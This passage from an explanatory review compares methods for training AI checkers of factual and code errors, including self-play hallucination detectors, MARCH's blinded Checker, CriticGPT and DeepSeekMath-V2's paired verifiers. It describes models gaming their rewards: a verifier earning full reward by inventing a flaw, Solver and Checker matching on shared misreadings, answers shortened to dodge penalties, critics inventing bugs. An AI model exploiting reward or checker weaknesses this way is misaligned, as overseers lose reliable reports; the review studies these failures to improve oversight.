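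A second test used LLM-AggreFact, a set of 11 benchmarks that ask whether a document supports a claim. Two rounds raised a smaller Qwen model's average macro-F1 from 82.5 to 84.4. The score rose on eight benchmarks and stayed the same on one, but it fell from 93.5 to 88.1 on a relabelled part of RAGTruth.

The researchers also tested whether the generator needs to keep learning. After the first round, the detector scored 83.3 with a generator that never changed, close to the 83.8 it scored with one that had learned. In the second round, training on the fixed generator's errors lowered the detector's score to 73.6, while training against the learning generator raised it to 84.4. Yang's group conclude that the gains over several rounds come from the evolving generator. But since the learning generator added only 0.6 points in the second round, its main benefit seems to be preventing the damage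 caused by repeated training on stale errors.

Both models in this contest were the same size, as they were in Kirchner's experiment, where that arrangement failed. The results may differ because Yang's detector has documents to check against, so it depends less on knowledge it shares with its opponent.

### A checker that cannot see the answer

*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without known answers or human labels. The model plays three roles. The Solver answers a question from a set of documents. The Proposer turns each important number in the answer into a question. The Checker answers those questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's answer.

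In one example, the Solver wrote that 78% of patients with a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe had a particular sleep disorder. The Proposer asked what percentage of these patients had the disorder, and the Checker had to find the figure for itself. The Checker answers each question several times, and its most frequent answer is used as its final answer.

If every number matches, the Solver and the Checker each score 0. If even one differs, both score −1.

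This reward is odd for a challenger because the Checker loses a point when it is right and the Solver is wrong. The Checker would score best by copying the Solver's number, but it is blinded to that number, so it does best by giving the one the Solver most likely wrote. As long as the Solver is usually right, that is the number in the documents.

Blinding can't remove a mistake that both roles make separately. Both roles are the same model reading the same documents, so if the model tends to take figures from the wrong row of a table, the two numbers may match and earn full reward. Training could make shared misreadings more common. Taking the most frequent of several answers doesn't help when the model misreads the table every time. Both roles would also be wrong if they relied on an outdated guideline.

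The questions also leak some information. If the Solver attaches a correct percentage to the wrong group of patients, the question names that wrong group too. A Checker that overlooks the mismatch will confirm the number.

The all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers. If each number has a 3% chance of a mismatch, an answer with five numbers avoids the penalty 86% of the time, and one with 20 numbers only 54%. Li and colleagues saw the number of questions fall during training. Telling the Proposer to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline.

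### What MARCH improved

Li's group started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and used a much larger one, Qwen3-235B, to judge whether the smaller model's answers agreed with the documents. On RAGTruth and FaithBench tasks, the average share of answers that agreed rose from 55% to about 75%. On FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of answers based on long documents, the share rose from 57% to between 80% and 85%, depending on the training data.

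These gains are large but probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used scores on the same benchmarks to choose which saved version of the model to report. The benchmarks measure how well the model writes, but nobody counted the Checker's hits and false alarms, so its precision and recall are unknown.

The benchmark closest to checking claims is ContextualJudgeBench, in which a model picks the better of two answers to a question about a document. After training, the model's average score rose from 29.7% to 52.3%, and its score on pairs of summaries that differed in faithfulness to the source rose from 34.8% to 58.0%. The trained model is evidently a better judge than the original, but choosing between two answers is easier than finding an error in one, because differences between the answers indicate where an error might be.

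Training the Checker along with the Solver helped in most comparisons. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it added 5.2 points with biomedical training questions and 2.3 with general ones. But with the general questions, the FACTS Grounding score fell from 80.1% to 76.6%. Li and colleagues didn't test a version where the Checker could see the Solver's answer, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement is due to blinding.

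The all-or-nothing reward outperformed one that fell in proportion to the number of mismatches (61.3 vs. 55.5). Scoring answers −1 or 0 also outperformed scoring them 0 or 1 (59.1 vs. 50.4), which is surprising because the two scales rank every answer identically. Li's group think penalties give a stronger signal early in training, when fully correct answers are scarce, but the gap could also reflect variation between training runs.

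Training several roles together can also be unstable. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that, in mathematics and search tasks, comparing every role's reward with a single shared average can cause sudden, oversized updates. Giving each role its own average largely prevented them.

### Real bugs and invented ones

Neither self-play nor MARCH checks whether a challenger's stated reason is right. The best evidence on that comes from code and mathematics. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that comments on faults in code.

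Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and a second model learned to predict their ratings. CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that this model would rate highly.

Planting bugs seems to have been essential. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse on both natural and planted bugs, as graded by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, which made their ratings less useful for training. This supports training on planted errors even when the aim is to catch natural ones, but McAleese and colleagues call the difference between the two kinds a key limitation.

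Critics that found more real bugs also tended to invent more. A long list of complaints is likelier to include the true one, and likelier to include a spurious one. The researchers managed this trade-off after training by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, so it acts like a lower penalty for false alarms. Developers can adjust the bonus to change the balance between catching bugs and raising false alarms without retraining the model, although the researchers didn't know which balance would be best. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but many more than human reviewers did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone, and the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs.

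### A second verifier for the faults

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses invented flaws during training. Its verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 1 (sound), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier's reward was originally 1 minus the gap between its score and an expert's. It could therefore earn the full reward by giving a fatally flawed proof a 0 because of a flaw it had invented.

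A factual challenger could do the same by disputing the 175 beats per minute for an imaginary reason. Most tests would count that as a hit, but the challenger would be telling the model that rewrites the answer to fix the wrong thing.

To prevent this, experts rated how accurate the verifier's lists of faults were, and the researchers trained a second verifier to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the two scores:

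reward = closeness to the expert's score × quality of the listed faults

The first verifier now gets zero reward if it lists an imaginary fault, even when it scores the proof correctly. The average quality of its fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. But the second verifier assigned those quality scores, and the first had been trained to earn high scores from it, so part of the rise may reflect errors the second verifier misses.

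The two verifiers also labelled new training data. The first examined each new proof many times, and the second voted on every fault it reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults received the lowest score the first verifier had given it, and a proof with none was labelled correct. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures. If a proof had a fault that neither verifier could detect, it would be labelled correct and would train the next verifier to accept that fault.

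The approach should suit factual claims, since confirming a reported contradiction is easier than finding one. Suppose a second checker confirms 90% of hits and 20% of false alarms. The useful challenger in the reward table would then keep about 22 of its 24 hits and about 10 of its 48.5 false alarms. Its precision would rise from 33% to 69%, and its recall would fall from 80% to 72%. The benefit would be smaller for claims missing from the source, because the second checker would have to search the whole source again.

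One factual counterpart is FaithLens, which Si and colleagues published in 2026. According to Yang and colleagues, its training rewards both the verdict and the quality of the explanation. It scores 86.4 on LLM-AggreFact, two points above the self-play detector. FaithLens also learned from a much larger model's explanations, so the score doesn't show how much the reward for good explanations contributed.

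### How close the tests came to everyday use

| Method | What it checks | Natural errors in the test | Share of errors in the test | Who made the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | School mathematics | Yes, with deliberate ones | 50% in one test | A larger, related model |
| Hallucination Self-Play | Answers from documents | Yes | Not reported | Other models |
| MARCH | Numbers in answers | No count of errors caught | Not applicable | The same model |
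| CriticGPT | Code, and some general answers | Yes, and planted ones | Low in one test | A related model |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Proofs | Yes | Not reported | A related model |

Self-play is the only one of the five with published precision and recall on other models' factual errors. Its precision of 81% depends on how many answers in RAGTruth contain an error. If a third do, the detector wrongly flags about 9% of correct answers. At that rate, its precision would fall to about 21% if only 3% of answers were wrong. This estimate is rough and uses averages over three tasks. The detector trained for *HalluPeer* had a similar drop in precision when it moved from planted errors to real reviews.

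McAleese's group tested CriticGPT in conditions closer to everyday use, on mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors reread "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%.

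If 6% is the true share of bad answers, CriticGPT was about five times as likely to object to a bad answer as to a good one. The real ratio is probably lower, because persuasive critiques may have led some reviewers to see faults that weren't there, and contractors reading without help must have missed some bad answers.
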